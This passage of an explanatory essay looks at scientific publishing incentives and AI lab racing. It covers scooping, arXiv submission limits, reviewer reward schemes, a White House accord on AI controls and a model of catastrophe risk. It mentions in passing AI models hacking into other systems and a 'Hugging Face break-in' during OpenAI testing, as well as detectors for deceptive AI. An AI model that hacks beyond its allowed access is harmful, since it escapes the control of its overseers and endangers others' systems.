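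Hill and Stein's study of protein races allows a rough estimate of what such rules could achieve. If every journal treated the two competing papers alike, the citation penalty for finishing second might shrink from 21% to about 4%, the gap between competing papers in the same journal. The next table applies that figure to the earlier example of two rival teams.

| What teams expect the second to get | Months before publishing | Quality |
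|---|---|---|
| 41% of the winner's reward, as surveyed biologists believed | 8 | 73% |
| 79%, the actual share of citations | 12 | 87% |
| 96%, if journals treated both papers alike | 16 | 93% |

Correcting the biologists' mistaken belief accounts for most of the improvement in quality and requires no new rule. The last row may be too optimistic, because scooped papers that reach a leading journal are probably better than most.

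Machine learning conferences already offer some protection to teams that are narrowly beaten to publication. They generally tell reviewers that authors need not compare their work with papers that appeared shortly before the deadline. This doesn't help a team whose rival published six months earlier.

More credit for second place could also attract copyists, which is one reason science rewards only the first result. Journals can guard against this by asking for dated proof that the second team had nearly finished, such as a preprint or a deposit in an archive. Crowding is harder to prevent. In the example, a team's expected reward is about 50% higher in the last row than in the first, so more researchers would join the popular project. That would waste effort if they all solved the same protein structure, but it would waste less if they built separate detectors for deceptive AI models and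 found each other's mistakes.

### Making each study harder to start

Tiokhin and colleagues' other remedy for haste was to require more setup for every study, whatever its size. An invented example shows why this works and what its drawback is. A researcher with no rivals earns credit in proportion to the quality of each paper, which improves the longer she works on it, as in the earlier examples. She spends however long on each paper earns her the most credit per year.

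| Setup for each paper | Further work on each paper | Quality of each paper | Papers a year | Total credit a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.2 months | 41% | 2.9 | 1.18 |
| 4 months | 5.8 months | 62% | 1.2 | 0.76 |

When a new paper takes a long time to set up, a researcher has less to gain by starting another, so she improves the one she has. Each paper is about 50% better, but her total output falls by more than a third. Society gains only if one better paper is worth at least 2.4 weaker ones, which may well be true for work on a safeguard that companies will rely on.

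The drawback is smaller if the publishing arrangement itself improves the research. Some journals review a study's plan before there are results, and promise to publish the paper if the authors follow the plan. The authors then don't need to hide a disappointing result to get published. Larger rewards for negative results led to smaller samples in Tiokhin and colleagues' simulation, but reviewers who see the plan can insist on a bigger sample.

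In psychology, Anne Scheel and colleagues found in 2021 that 44% of papers with pre-approved plans supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Researchers may choose pre-approval for ideas they doubt, which could explain some of the difference. Still, a success rate of 96% is hard to explain unless many negative results go unpublished.

This format would suit the hypothetical team with the deception detector. The team's plan would list the benchmarks and the models from a second company, so the team could not quietly drop tests that went badly. The format would suit exploratory work less well, and if review was slow, the models the team meant to test could be out of date before it finished.

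### Limiting how many papers people submit

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that month's papers generated almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators. The Chinese technology journalist 闻乐 (2026) reports that arXiv also complained of authors splitting one study into several "salami papers".

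A limit on submissions makes each one more valuable, so an author with three thin papers has a reason to combine them. Rejected papers count towards the limit too, which should discourage people from submitting work that isn't ready. But a replication uses up as much of the allowance as a new discovery, so a researcher allowed only two submissions may put off the replication.

Avasthi (2026) objects that moderators' time now limits how much science enters the record. Researchers who use AI tools well can get from a question to a sound result in days, and the limit holds them back along with people who submit junk.

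The limit is also easy to get around. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting.

One month's total cannot show whether the limit works, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. Monthly growth in submissions averaged nearly 3% over the previous two years, so they could keep rising even if the limit kept some papers out. The time of year also affects the total. October's, for example, could be higher because NeurIPS announced its decisions in late September and some authors wait for acceptance before posting.

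The limit could also work as intended and barely change the total. Suppose 1,000 people had each planned to submit four papers in October. The limit would block 2,000 papers, and if co-authors submitted half of those, the total would fall by 1,000, or about 2.5%. A month of ordinary growth would hide a drop that small. A better test would be to follow people who used to submit three or more papers a month, count the papers their co-authors submit for them, and check whether their papers become more substantial.

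Conferences have also tried limiting how many papers each author can submit. In *Want Better ML Reviews?*, Zhong (2026) argues that these limits mostly change whose names appear on papers. At ICLR in 2025, the most prolific author had 42 submissions and the 25th most prolific had 21, but nobody was first author of more than seven. A limit of 21 would therefore have affected at most 24 people. Even if all of them had submitted 42 papers, the limit would have removed about 500 of the conference's 11,603 submissions, and many of those people could have taken their names off some papers instead. Zhong acknowledges having no direct evidence that authors do this.

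If authors don't adjust to the limit, it can hurt co-authors who stayed within it. When a professor exceeds it by five papers and the conference rejects five, one of them may be a doctoral student's only submission of the year.

### Rewarding careful reviewers

Zhong thinks the deeper problem is that authors lose nothing by submitting unfinished work again and again, while reviewers gain nothing by reading it carefully. Conferences have punished only the worst cases. The computer vision conference CVPR rejected 19 otherwise acceptable papers in 2025 because their authors had behaved irresponsibly as reviewers, mostly by abandoning their reviews. Some conferences have required every qualified author to review, but Zhong suspects that people forced to review do the minimum.

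Zhong proposes a currency that several conferences would share. A standard review might earn one point, an emergency review two, and recognition as an outstanding reviewer three more. Reviewers could spend five points to skip a round of reviewing, and authors could spend 50 on an extra expert opinion or 100 on free registration. Conferences could also deduct points for bad behaviour too minor to justify rejecting a paper.

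These numbers are only examples, but with them most points would come from finishing reviews, so the scheme could reward quick reviews in the way that universities reward quick papers. Someone who had an AI system write 100 bland reviews could attend a conference free. The points for outstanding reviews would counter this only if the organisers could recognise such reviews, and busy organisers may judge by length and polish. The reward also has to be large enough, because in Liu and colleagues' game a small one leaves a conference stuck with careless papers and hurried reviews.

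A new journal for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, plans to pay its reviewers. Its managing editors, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, think that reviewing is a public good that too few people supply. Machine learning conferences serve some alignment research well, but theoretical work that does not improve a benchmark score often has no suitable venue. Online forums publish such work quickly but don't certify that it is sound.

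The journal's editors intend to publish each accepted paper with a guide in which the reviewers explain its main contribution and its weaknesses. This would reward reviewers for noticing a missing check and inform readers of it. The editors hope to eventually publish papers about a month after submission. In early 2026 they had funding for the first year and expected to accept submissions from April at the earliest.

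The journal could make slow theoretical work more attractive if employers value its papers. It will do less to discourage careless experiments, at least initially. The organisers don't yet plan to publish replications of experiments, and one of them considers judging studies by their plans a low priority because theoretical work is less prone to selective publication.

### Keeping the race and making checks cheaper

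People who defend competition would keep the rewards for being first and help rivals find mistakes sooner. Authors could share their code, funders could pay for replications, and prizes could reward people who find serious errors.

Such checks would also change what authors do before they publish. In the earlier example of Heesen's model, a published error earned its author half as much credit as an accurate result. Suppose instead that an author whose error is found loses as much credit as an accurate result would have earned.

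| Share of published errors that others find | Accuracy that earns the author most credit |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| A tenth | 51% |
| A third | 58% |
| Two-thirds | 65% |

If errors are useless but harmless, 58% is also the best level for society, and if they do harm, the best level may be 65%. Occasional spot checks would therefore change little. No funder could afford to check two-thirds of all machine learning papers, but a funder could check the few safeguards that companies use.

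Heavy penalties for errors could backfire by giving authors a reason to keep their code private. Journals could require authors to share their code and penalise them less for mistakes they correct themselves. Prizes for finding errors may also attract trivial complaints, so the organisers would have to decide which errors matter.

### What the White House Accord requires

None of these remedies affects when a company releases a model. The main recent attempt to influence company behaviour is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September 2026 after a series of alarming AI incidents. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

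Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the one-page text. Each company commits itself to four layers of control:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, including whether they hack into other systems
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently
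- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. The accord is voluntary, although its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

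The accord could reduce corner-cutting. OpenAI had not used its product monitoring system during the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and an outside auditor might have asked why. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the auditors' findings, and it carries no penalties. It also sets no minimum time for testing, so the hypothetical company that cut its virus tests from four weeks to five days could do the same again, as long as its controls operated as intended.

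Gan points out that the accord leaves each lab free to develop AI as fast as it likes. In his model, if audits led every lab to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Labs would offset part of this substantial benefit by raising the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%. If they devoted the same share to safety under a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%.

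### One careful lab compared with a common rule

A company worried about the race could slow down by itself. Gan calculates what would happen if one of three labs cut its capability research and the other two then chose whatever share suited them best.

| Share of computing power the careful lab spends on capability research | Share its rivals then choose | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three had to match the careful lab |
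|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

When only one lab limits itself, it achieves between 27% and 30% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound every lab. That is less than the lab's one-third share of the industry, even though its rivals also slow down a little.

The rivals' response could go the other way. With one lab out of contention, the other two are each more likely to win the prize, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe. But a small lead also matters more in a contest between two. In Gan's model, slight restraint by one of three labs makes the others speed up if the prize is worth less than three times what a losing lab keeps. With four labs, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than eight times what a losing lab keeps.

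If all three labs merely promised to go slowly, each would gain by breaking the promise. The promise might hold if the labs could watch each other and respond, as the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can.

A common rule would have serious costs of its own:

- Delay: under the rule that suits Gan's labs best, the most advanced AI arrives more than four years later, and anyone whom it could have cured or made richer has to wait.
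- Enforcement: a lab that secretly breaks the rule gets ahead of everyone who obeys it. Inspectors would need to know what each company's chips are doing, and capability and safety research run on the same chips.
- Competition law: rivals who agree to slow down may look like a cartel. Gan suggests keeping agreements about the pace of research separate from any agreement on prices or output, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless.
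- Foreign rivals: a national rule would not bind companies abroad.

Whether these drawbacks are worth accepting depends on how dangerous AI is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the rule that is best for the labs lowers it to about 4%. The labs would then take about 48 months by Gan's formula for arrival dates, so the public would wait 30 extra months for a reduction of 21 percentage points. In the more dangerous case, the public would wait 51 extra months for a reduction of 69 points.

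### Which remedies work if only one institution adopts them

A funder can pay for replications without anyone else's agreement, and finding an error helps everyone who relied on the result. It can also employ researchers who don't need to be first, as governments did with structural genomics groups. A single journal can give scooped teams somewhere to publish by accepting their papers, but those teams will still hurry if they care more about journals that reject scooped work.

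A university acting alone has less influence. It can stop counting papers when it promotes professors, but its doctoral students will apply for jobs at places that still count them. If one conference limits submissions, researchers may send their surplus papers to the next one. Zhong's points could begin at one conference, but reviewers would value them more if several conferences accepted them.

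A change can sometimes work even if only some authors cooperate. Tang and colleagues imagine a conference where authors can volunteer their papers for a 10% chance of random rejection before review. With fewer papers to read, reviewers judge the rest more accurately. Only authors with weaker papers have reason to volunteer, and only if they care about the quality of what the conference publishes. Volunteering achieves more than 80% of the possible improvement when authors give 10% of the weight to their own success, but almost none when they give it 90%.

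Tang and colleagues offer the lottery as a thought experiment, and their assumptions favour it. They assume that reviewing improves very quickly as the load falls, so that removing a tenth of the papers would cut the random error in scores by more than half. If reviewing improved less than that, the lottery could do more harm than good by throwing out sound papers.

A company can benefit its own users by hiring an outside auditor, extending its tests or publishing its failures, even if its rivals do none of these. It gains much less by slowing its research when its rivals don't, because a faster rival might still cause a catastrophe that harms its users.
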